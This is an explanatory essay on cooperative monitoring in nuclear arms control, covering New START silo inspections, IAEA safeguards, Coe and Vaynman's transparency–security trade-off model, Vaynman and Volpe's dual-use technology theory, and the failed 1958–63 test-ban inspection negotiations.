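# Cooperative Monitoring in Nuclear Arms Control and the Limits of Disclosure

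## What nuclear inspections check and what they can give away

Nuclear arms control consists of agreements by which states limit their nuclear weapons, renounce them or stop testing them. Parties to such an agreement usually want to check on one another. Cooperative monitoring is checking by means the monitored state has agreed to, such as inspections, data exchanges and sensors on its territory. States have bargained over it since the test-ban talks of 1958. Much of the bargaining has concerned secrecy, because an inspector who enters a missile base or a uranium plant sees more than the agreement covers. Anything a monitor learns beyond whether the state is complying is collateral information.

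### An inspection at Minot

On 21 August 2011, Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota received notice of a visit by Russian inspectors, and the United States had 24 hours to get them there. The visit was held under New START, a US–Russian treaty that had entered into force that February. Ten inspectors came, with eight escorts from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that accompanies such visits. *First New START inspection a success* (Hernandez 2011) reports that the inspectors came to check the declared number and types of long-range missiles deployed at the base. The base's staff had prepared with tabletop discussions and mock inspections.

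The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets the rules for a visit of this kind. Within an hour of the inspectors naming a base, the host must stop moving missiles out of it, and it may not begin putting warheads on deployed missiles or taking them off. The inspectors then pick a silo. To show that it is the right one, the host takes a satellite reading with its own receiver, which the inspectors have tested and sealed. The reading must fall within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude of the declared position, or about 370 metres from north to south, which is close enough to identify the silo without establishing its precise position.

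The inspectors watch the silo door open from a spot normally within 50 metres. The crew may then prepare the front of the missile out of the inspectors' sight and cover each warhead, if the inspectors have had the chance to look at the covers beforehand. At the end, each inspector has up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away.

Inspectors must learn whether this is the silo they chose, whether it holds a missile, how many warheads the missile carries, and whether anyone has hidden a warhead in the meantime. Checking an empty silo can matter as much as checking a full one. *Russians make history as START draws to end* (Knee, 2009) describes how Russian teams at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming could ask to look into the silos of Peacekeeper missiles, which the United States had deactivated in 2005.

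The inspectors could learn much more with the covers off. The size and shape of a bare warhead's casing would give a weapons engineer some idea of the bomb inside, and a detailed radiation measurement would reveal something about its materials. Even with the covers on, an attentive inspector could time the crew, note how the silo door works, and remember the roads and guard posts. These details aren't needed to count warheads, but they could be useful to an officer planning an attack on the base.

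### Reactor fuel, bomb material and the parts of a missile force

Power reactors and nuclear bombs both get their energy from a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. A reactor holds this reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat, while a bomb lets it grow out of control in a tiny fraction of a second. Physicists call a material fissile if even slow neutrons can split its atoms. The two most important fissile materials for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

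Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. According to Erickson, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, energy programmes use uranium enriched to about 5 percent and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

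A state with a stock of reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent uranium-235 has already done most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove 860 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 140. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only about 132 more, leaving 7 in roughly 8. This arithmetic is simplified, since real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste and the effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. The state can also use the same kind of machine for the remaining enrichment. In April 2021, Erickson recounts, inspectors verified that Iran was feeding uranium into centrifuges set up to enrich it from 5 percent to 60 percent.

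Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some plutonium, because atoms of uranium-238 in the fuel absorb neutrons and turn by stages into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can be made into fresh reactor fuel or used in a bomb.

The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon: 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched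 uranium metal, one to three weeks from their pure compounds, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else. Because the times differ so much, inspectors need to check some stores much more often than others.

An inspector of a civil plant has to establish how much nuclear material there is, how enriched it is and where it goes, but generally does not need to know how the machines work inside.

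On the military side, a warhead is the explosive device. A missile carries one warhead or, often, several, each in a cone-shaped re-entry vehicle that protects it on the way back through the atmosphere. A launcher fires the missile and can be a silo, a special truck or a tube in a submarine. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* lists the treaty's separate limits for each. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

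Launchers are by far the easiest to count, since silos show up in satellite photographs. Warheads are small, secret and easy to hide. Earlier agreements therefore used missiles and launchers as a stand-in for warheads, as the US National Academies explain in a study of nuclear weapons monitoring. Each side worked out the largest number of warheads that a type of missile could carry, partly from the radio signals the missile sent during test flights.

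### Watching from outside and being let in

National technical means are a state's own sensors, such as satellites, seismic stations and listening posts, which it uses without the other side's help. From the early 1960s they let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles without entering each other's territory. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified, relied on them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) notes that both countries nonetheless observed its provisions until 1986, with no on-site inspections.

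Even satellite monitoring has required some restraint from the monitored state, such as a promise not to conceal missiles. Morić and Korda propose that a host go further by opening silo doors, or exposing the warheads on a missile, as a foreign satellite passes overhead. This counts as cooperative monitoring even though no inspectors visit. They acknowledge that a satellite could not distinguish real warheads from decoys, so the count would only give the maximum number of real warheads.

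The other side already has satellite photographs of the host's silos, so refusing an inspection does not keep them secret. An inspection gives away only what inspectors learn beyond what the photographs show.

Cooperative monitoring takes several forms, and treaties usually combine them:

- Declarations are a state's own account of what it has and where. Inspectors need one in order to have anything to check, and it can be a large disclosure in itself. Under New START each side told the other the location of every deployed missile and bomber and the number of warheads on it, which was a first for an arms control treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
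- On-site visits compare the declaration with what is there. START, the treaty of 1991, had twelve types of inspection and exhibition by the count in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique of the later treaty. New START had two types of inspection and allowed 18 visits a year, or about one every three weeks, as an official explains in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Russians are coming to inspect*.
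- At a permanent post, foreign monitors stay beside a factory and check what passes through its gate. They see the traffic but not the assembly line.
- Seals show whether anyone has opened a door or a container. They range from tamper-indicating tape to electronic chips, and they give away almost nothing else.
- Cameras keep watch between visits. At civil nuclear sites they run while the inspectors are elsewhere, as Georgia Tech describes. New START used cameras much more sparingly: the host supplied the camera, took the picture and printed it, and only when the inspectors had a question about an object or a building.
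- Radiation detectors can confirm that nuclear fuel is what its owner says it is. With warheads they are a more delicate matter, because a full measurement could expose the design. Under New START the host could use a neutron counter to show that an object was not nuclear, and the treaty gave the detector no other role.

### Rival inspectors and agency inspectors

The inspectors at Minot worked for the government that the base exists to deter. Rivals expect this when they write treaties, so they include rules to control the visitors. Under START, each side had to submit its inspectors' names, dates of birth and places of birth in advance, and the other side could object to any inspector, according to the US Department of State's *Inspection Protocol*. Under New START, the escorts decided how the inspectors travelled, and the host could impound any equipment it thought could be used for something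 besides inspection. Both sides tolerated these visits partly because American teams had the same rights at Russian bases, and a host that obstructed a visit could expect the same treatment when its own inspectors next went abroad.

IAEA inspectors do a different job, applying safeguards, which are the accounting, surveillance and inspection of nuclear material in peaceful use. *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) follows a routine check of a power plant. After meeting the operator, the inspector spends up to an hour comparing records of the fuel the plant has bought, stored and used with the rate at which the plant has been running. The inspector then spends several hours in the reactor hall checking the seals on the reactor, the fresh fuel, the cameras and the spent fuel pond, where a blue glow in the water shows that the used fuel assemblies are there. The IAEA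 also works on a different scale, having carried out more than 3,000 such checks in the field at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

An international inspection agency has no missiles to aim at the sites it visits, and it must report its findings to all its members. It is also supposed to keep what it sees confidential. Most hosts therefore find its inspectors easier to accept than a rival's. But the inspectors, about 385 people from some 80 countries in 2016, are still citizens of states. The agency also relies on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*), so a suspicious host may well wonder whether it also passes information to them. And a country without nuclear weapons that opens its plants to the agency gets no right to send its own inspectors to other countries in return.

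### Four kinds of secret

The secrets that governments have guarded from inspectors fall into four kinds: weapon design, military vulnerability, industrial know-how and the security of the regime.

Weapon design covers how a warhead works, including its materials, dimensions and layout. The National Academies found that the United States and Russia were still reluctant to share anything they considered close to such details, even after years of joint work between their weapons laboratories. Part of the worry, which both countries share, is that a leaked design could help another state or a terrorist group build a bomb.

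A state's military vulnerability depends on where its weapons are, how well it protects them and how fast it can move or use them. Access that lets inspectors verify compliance can also reveal these details and help the inspecting side in a war, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. The problem is worse for states with fewer weapons, because an enemy that knew every location might hope to destroy them all at once. Covering a weapon during an inspection does not hide its location. Inspections of civil sites can raise the same fear. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under military threat (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). By then, Iran had kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025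 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Either fear of another attack or a wish to hide something could explain Iran's behavior.

Industrial know-how is information a competitor would pay for, such as the design of a centrifuge or a step in making fuel. Under the IAEA's standard rules, a state may ask for a special accounting zone around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat call the result a "black box". Routine inspection normally leaves it out, but the agency can still account for the material that goes in and comes out. The box keeps an inspection of one activity from revealing secrets about others. The categories do overlap, since a centrifuge design is valuable to a rival firm and more valuable still to a government that wants a bomb.

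Regime security concerns a government's hold on power. The secrets involved include where the leader sleeps, who guards the palace and how the secret police communicate, and the fear is that a leak would lead to a coup or an assassination. Baker's list of the pressures on negotiators includes state and commercial secrets, security threats and national sovereignty, but not the survival of a government, perhaps because much of the list draws on talks between Washington and Moscow. Neither government had much reason to think that inspectors would help to overthrow it, whereas Iraq's government had more reason to think so in the 1990s.

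### The cases by date

- 1958: talks on a ban on nuclear tests begin.
- 1970: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for most inspection of civil nuclear energy, enters into force.
- 1980: work begins on rules for inspecting centrifuge plants, with submarine fuel a later problem.
- 1987: the United States and the Soviet Union sign the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.
- 1991: the same two states sign START, the forerunner of New START.
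- 1991 to 2026: governments quarrel over access, and over its uses, in Iraq, China and Iran.
- 1993: Russia agrees to sell uranium from its weapons to the United States, and the measurement of secret objects becomes a practical problem.

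## The argument that disclosure decides whether inspection is possible

Rivals who arm against each other often end up poorer, with much the same balance of power as before. Both would do better under an agreement to stop, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is the transparency–security trade-off. They find the common explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete because a government that isn't cheating can prove it by letting the other side in to look.

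### A floor and a ceiling for inspection

Coe and Vaynman set the argument out as a game in which two states divide something both want, such as territory or influence. The host is the state that might arm, and the monitor is its rival. In each period the monitor either offers the host a share or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A host that receives an offer decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If it accepts, it chooses whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may fail, in which case the host has to try again, but a success is obvious to everyone.

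The monitor may still detect a failed attempt. If the host is closed, the monitor has some chance of noticing, but only through its own satellites, spies and eavesdropping. If the host admits inspectors or hands over data, that chance rises, but what the inspectors see may also help the monitor and hurt the host in a war. Earlier researchers mostly ignored or played down this wartime effect, and Coe and Vaynman's main result depends on it.

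Their Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal without inspectors:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the host's temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success raises the host's payoff from V, what it gets if the deal collapses, to W, what it gets once armed. The discount factor δ < 1 reduces the value of gains that arrive a period later. On the left-hand side, S is the surplus, everything the two sides save by neither arming nor fighting. The monitor can pass the surplus to the host as a reward for compliance and withdraw it on learning of an attempt. It learns of an attempt if the attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails and monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ.

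The condition sets a floor under τ. If satellites and spies alone can reach the floor, the two sides can make a deal with no inspections at all. If they can't, the host has to open up, and Proposition 3 applies. The floor is still there, with τ now standing for the better odds that inspectors bring, and a second condition joins it:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is the monitor's expected payoff from a conflict fought while the host is open. The terms after it are what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 represents the current period's division, which both sides have already settled, and the right-hand side is the value of the whole dispute over time. If the two sides' alternatives add up to more than there is to share, no division will satisfy both, and one of them will break the deal. M grows as inspectors see more, so this condition limits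 how much access they can have.

A deal that relies on inspectors needs a level of access between the floor and the ceiling. If access had no effect on a war, there would be no ceiling. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In their model, fear of cheating prevents a deal only when the host can't safely allow enough access to dispel it.

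### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the disputed prize yields 1 in every period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10. Each attempt to arm lowers the host's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time. Conflict is worth 4 to each side while the host is unarmed. Once the host is armed, conflict is worth 8 to the host and 1 to the monitor. Satellites and spies detect an attempt 20 percent of the time.

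Without a deal, the host keeps trying to arm and the monitor tolerates it. The formulas in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman give the host a payoff of 4 and the monitor about 5.47. The remaining 0.53 of the total of 10 is the expected cost of the host's attempts, which is the surplus a deal could save.

An attempt to cheat gives the host a one-in-ten chance of gaining 4, which is worth 0.36 after discounting and 0.26 after subtracting the cost of 0.1. The host also risks losing the surplus, worth 0.47 after discounting. With 20 percent detection, it loses the surplus 28 percent of the time (10 percent because the attempt succeeds and 18 percent because it fails and the monitor notices). The expected loss is 0.13, which is less than 0.26, so the host is better off cheating. The expected loss reaches 0.26 only when the chance of detection is about 0.50, which is the floor, and the monitor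 can't reach that level without inspectors.

Now suppose that inspections leave the host's value from war at 4 but raise the monitor's by 1 per unit of added detection. Inspections that lift detection from 0.2 to 0.5 then raise the monitor's value only from 4 to 4.3, and the monitor still prefers the deal. Any detection level from 0.50 up will work, including perfect detection.

The monitor's value from conflict might instead rise by 8 per unit if, for example, the inspectors' route ran past the host's command bunkers. The host can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 4.29 to it from the next period on, so a deal can give the monitor at most 5.71. The monitor's value from conflict reaches 5.71 when detection is about 0.41, and beyond that the monitor would rather attack. The most a deal can give the monitor is now less than the least it would accept, so no deal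 exists, although the host is no more tempted to cheat than before. With these numbers, deals stop being possible when the rise reaches about 4.9 per unit.

### What officials wrote about inspection

Coe and Vaynman look for this reasoning in three settings: Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the interwar case, the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts".

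Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, since a factory for civil aircraft could soon produce bombers. France insisted on inspectors and Britain refused them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far British stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The case fits the model only loosely, because the model concerns an enemy that gains an advantage, while the main danger here was that a friendly state would lose confidence.

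The CIA's 1951 paper *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* discusses a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count each other's forces and weapons, including atomic weapons. It recommends disclosing the least sensitive information first and excluding research, manufacturing processes and new weapons altogether. It also recommends that inspectors check numbers, types and sizes, but not technical specifications.

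The CIA accepted that these restrictions would also reduce what the United States learned about Soviet forces. Because Moscow already knew far more about the United States than Washington knew about the Soviet Union, CIA analysts thought that careful phasing could at first give the Americans the more valuable information. Soviet hosts had good reason to fear what American inspectors would learn, which the analysts counted as a benefit.

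The estimate is good evidence that officials saw the trade-off, but weaker evidence that the trade-off prevented an agreement, because its authors were also convinced that the Soviet Union would sign in bad faith. Advisers who believe that will urge caution regardless of what inspectors might see.

### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

In the illustration, the result depended on how fast the danger grew with access. Coe and Vaynman expect this to depend partly on the host. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants has less to lose from a visit than one that runs its plants through a secretive army. It also depends on what the agreement limits. Under a ban on making fissile material, inspectors would visit reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which are large, few and slow to produce material. Under a ban on turning the material into weapons, they would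 have to visit military bases, because engineers could do that work quickly and disguise it as ordinary explosives testing.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop the second half of this argument into a theory of technology. They observe that almost every military technology is related to civilian technologies, and they describe each military technology by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the two differ in appearance, development and deployment, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. Low distinguishability creates a detection constraint, because outsiders need a closer look to know whether a state is cheating.

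Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. High integration creates a disclosure constraint because an inspector who examines one drone factory, for example, also learns about many other drones and whatever is near them.

Combining the two gives four zones. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into them, from artillery to lasers, and split some by period to make 29 episodes:

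| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Permissive zone: few obstacles to a deal. 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970 | Disclosure constraint: deals rely on national intelligence or restricted visits. 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Detection constraint: deals need intrusive inspection, and states can tolerate it. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | Dead zone: deals mostly fail. 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and, after 1970, satellites |

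They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too.

Nuclear technology scores badly on distinguishability, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. It scores well on integration because little else depends on it. Nuclear weapons serve a narrow set of missions, civil nuclear plants mainly make electricity, and both tend to be kept apart from other activities for safety and security. Vaynman and Volpe write that isolated technology creates "natural firebreaks or moats" around whatever the inspectors are checking. An inspector can therefore learn a great deal about an atomic energy programme and still know little about the country's tanks, aircraft or war plans.

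This firebreak comes with the technology, so negotiators don't have to build it, but it protects only what lies outside the nuclear programme. Vaynman and Volpe grant that inspections could help an enemy target the nuclear plants. When West German officials objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they complained of industrial espionage against their nuclear firms.

### The anti-satellite talks

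Unlike nuclear technology, satellites did not stay isolated from wider military and commercial activity. At first they did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could usually tell a scientific satellite from a military one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no verification provisions because US officials trusted their own intelligence to spot a violation. In the 1970s spacecraft got better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces came to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses began using them for shipping and surveying.

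The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that the Shuttle would never serve as an anti-satellite weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites.

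By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. The administration recognised that inspections might help, but thought the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

Bad relations don't fully explain this. The first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments signed SALT II that June. During the last round of talks, they were also working out elaborate inspections for missiles.

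However, a government that dislikes a ban has a motive for calling it unverifiable, and the Reagan administration was planning missile defences in space that a ban might have hampered. The Carter administration provides better evidence because it wanted a ban, yet the record of a meeting in August 1977 shows that its senior officials already expected verification to be extremely difficult. This supports the part of the argument about detection. The main evidence for the part about disclosure is the 1984 report to Congress, in which the Reagan administration was defending its own policy.

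### How far to trust the coding

Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves. In the codebook they published with the article, the coder decides how much weight each attribute deserves, gives an overall score of high or low, and then records what happened in negotiations. The codebook includes a check on whether drawing a technology's boundaries differently would change the scores, but no step in which a second person scores the technology without knowing the outcome.

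Chemical and biological technology show the risk of classifying a technology by the outcome the theory is supposed to explain. In Vaynman and Volpe's summary table, chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 have identical scores: hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces, and widely used in the civilian economy. Yet they place chemical technology in the zone where intrusive inspection can work and biological technology in the dead zone. These placements match the treaties, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Vaynman and Volpe place chemical technology where they do because its weapons had a niche military role, but they describe biological weapons in the same way, so it is hard to see what separates the two other than whether their treaties included inspections.

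The theory is also hard to contradict. By Vaynman and Volpe's own grading, 23 of the 29 episodes support it strongly, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. They predict a "severe but surmountable" obstacle for technologies under a detection constraint, so both a treaty with inspectors and the superpowers' failure to agree on a missile freeze in the 1960s count as strong support.

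They were stricter than they had to be in leaving out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors, electricity and the combustion engine. Ten of the twelve excluded examples they list would have fallen in the dead zone, and since no state has seriously tried to limit them, each would have seemed to support the theory.

The missile freeze raises a further difficulty. Talks failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead credit the move of missiles into silos while space launchers grew larger and stayed on open pads. Documents support their explanation. A 1962 US intelligence estimate describes Soviet military and space programmes that shared boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 analysts could easily tell the two apart. Either way, the United States could now see enough from outside to drop its demand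 for inspectors. SALT I is therefore evidence about detection, but very little evidence about whether disclosure is what stops inspections.

Nuclear technology, the most important case here, is one of 29 episodes. It runs from 1945 to 2020 and covers only the capacity to make fissile material, while treaties on nuclear missiles are counted under rockets and cruise missiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, which have no warheads to hide at their nuclear sites. These countries may have accepted inspectors because nuclear technology is isolated or because the states with the most to lose were exempt, and we can't tell which from a single case. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge research showing that the superpowers pressed other countries to join, and claim only that technology has an effect of its own, all else being equal.

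Political will is the most serious rival explanation. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that leaders judge how much secrecy they need and can change their minds. In the mid-1980s Soviet leaders decided that they needed less, which helped make the INF Treaty possible. If leaders see less danger in inspections once they want an agreement, the trade-off may partly depend on political will, and the failure of talks does not by itself show that the trade-off was severe. The argument therefore needs evidence of what officials feared before anyone knew how the talks would end, which is why the British and American papers are useful.

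Political will explains whether governments sign a treaty better than it explains the treaty's rules. Washington and Moscow both wanted New START, yet they let the crew at a base like Minot cover the warheads before inspectors came near, a rule that only a concern about disclosure explains.

### Better sensors and outside monitors

A better sensor catches more cheating, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether it makes agreements easier depends on where it is. A satellite that can pick out smaller objects makes agreements easier, because the treaty exposes nothing the satellite's owner couldn't already see. A better sensor that the host has to let in may collect more evidence of compliance but also more collateral information. In the illustration above, an instrument that raised detection to 0.50 would do more harm than good if it also made the danger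 grow at 8 per unit instead of 1.

The host needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which means limits on what the instrument collects and a way to confirm that the limits hold. A human inspector offers only some of this, because the host can set the route and length of the visit, and even confiscate the notes, but can't stop the inspector from looking around or remembering. With a fixed camera, the two sides can agree in advance on the line of sight and the sharpness of the picture.

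A surveillance drone is harder to accept because it might stray from its path, and its owner would have to reveal how it works to prove that it can't. Old, familiar equipment can therefore be more acceptable than the best available. Concealment technology also has mixed effects. A host that can hide unrelated secrets more easily can let inspectors closer, but if it can also hide violations, the inspectors will need to come closer.

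As another solution, Coe and Vaynman suggest giving the access to a third party. This monitor would go wherever it needed to and tell the rival only whether the host was complying. In principle, that removes the trade-off, since the rival learns nothing it could use in a war. But the rival must trust the monitor to report cheating, and the host must trust it to keep secrets, which was hard in Iraq, where the United States reportedly placed its own agents among the UN inspectors. Egel and Vaynman name the IAEA as a candidate for this role.

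These two kinds of trust can conflict. The host is safer when a monitor passes on less information, but a monitor that reports only yes or no can't show its evidence, so a rival that doubts the answer will ask to see more.

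## Nuclear test bans: a failed inspection quota and a later success

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Public alarm over fallout had pushed their governments to send them. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The scientists proposed a network of 170 control posts, which they expected to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious signal justified a visit.

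The three nuclear powers opened negotiations on 31 October 1958 and paused testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, but the talks continued.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces mostly pressure waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side and arrive after the pressure waves. With a clear record, a seismologist can tell an explosion from an earthquake. But a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock has a magnitude of only about 4, and after its waves have crossed a continent, the fainter ones may disappear into background noise, leaving a signal that could be either. The Soviet Union had many earthquakes of this size, especially in Kamchatka and around Tashkent.

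The stations could therefore detect more events than they could identify. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), gives this as the reason the United States wanted a limited number of inspections each year. The Soviet Union answered that each side's own instruments were enough.

A government might also try to hide a test. At the request of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed the ban, his colleague Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its seismic signal. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the example of a one-kiloton explosion a kilometre down in salt, which would need a cavity about 25 metres in radius. The government would have to remove some 65,000 cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing. By 2012, experts had argued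 for 50 years over whether a state could do this secretly with a bomb of significant size.

### What a visit would find, and what else it would expose

Only an on-site inspection could settle a doubtful case. Inspectors would go to the area where seismographs had located the event and look for radioactivity, disturbed ground, and signs of drilling or mining. Finding radioactive debris underground would prove that the event was a nuclear explosion.

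Washington at first wanted 20 visits a year. Burr and Montford explain that the figure came from the idea of sampling 20 percent of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors picked among 100 events at random, their chance of investigating any one secret test would be 20 percent with 20 visits, 7 percent with seven, and 3 percent with three. Their chance of investigating at least one of five secret tests would be about 67, 30 and 14 percent, respectively. Real inspectors would do better because they would start with the most suspicious events. How many visits would be enough depends on how much a government tempted to cheat fears exposure.

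Moscow objected to what the inspectors would see on the way. A suspicious event could happen anywhere, so foreigners might have to cross any part of a closed country to reach it. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution during the journey if the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could move freely within a limited area. He also admitted that an event might coincide with a sensitive defence installation, and called this "a real problem". Nuclear tests are isolated from most other military activity, but this does little to protect other military secrets if nobody knows in advance where the inspectors will need to go.

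Soviet leaders had some evidence for their suspicion. Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", and in May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, just before a summit at which the two sides had hoped to agree. According to Krass's study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the two sides also disagreed on principle. American officials thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while Soviet officials regarded inspection before disarmament as espionage.

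Khrushchev gave a more specific reason in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Between the wars, the British Admiralty had feared the same kind of discovery. A memoir is weaker evidence than a document from the time because its author knows how things turned out, but during the talks Khrushchev also complained to the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted to bring spies into the country.

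### From twenty visits to seven

In August 1960, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

A misunderstanding made the next round of talks worse. In October 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. Khrushchev came to believe that the United States might accept two to four visits, and in December he offered two or three. Dean told Kennedy that the only range he had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy considered that range a large concession and had expected Khrushchev to match it. Khrushchev replied in January 1963 that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to a few visits only for the sake of a treaty.

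The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections in February. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). But Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, reported a "complete impasse" and saw no sign that Moscow would accept five or six inspections, the fallback that officials had considered (*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*).

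On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would allow no inspections. The envoys, whose report appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, answered that they would settle for a ban in three environments without inspection. The three governments signed this ban, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could watch for explosions with its own instruments, but it does not prohibit underground tests.

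Banning all but underground tests removed most of the fallout and the need for inspectors, but it also let the arms race continue underground, where testing became routine.

### Who decides how much verification is enough

Nancy Gallagher, who has studied the American test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton, offers a rival explanation for the failure. She argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement among officials, legislators and other governments, not a standard determined by monitoring technology, and that opponents of a treaty can reopen the settlement by pointing to a violation that inspectors might miss. Daley (2026) similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* that the quota figures of three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

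Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate demanded an ironclad one. New American data in 1959 seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had underestimated how hard it was to identify tests. The data were wrong, but they held up the talks. Kennedy himself was willing to consider six inspection visits, or even five.

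Some opponents would have fought the treaty however many inspections it allowed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued in April 1963 that the United States needed an energetic testing programme to keep its lead in nuclear weapons.

But opponents did not raise the official demand, which fell from 20 to 7 during these years. Their influence came from the treaty's need for Senate approval, which limited how much Kennedy could safely concede.

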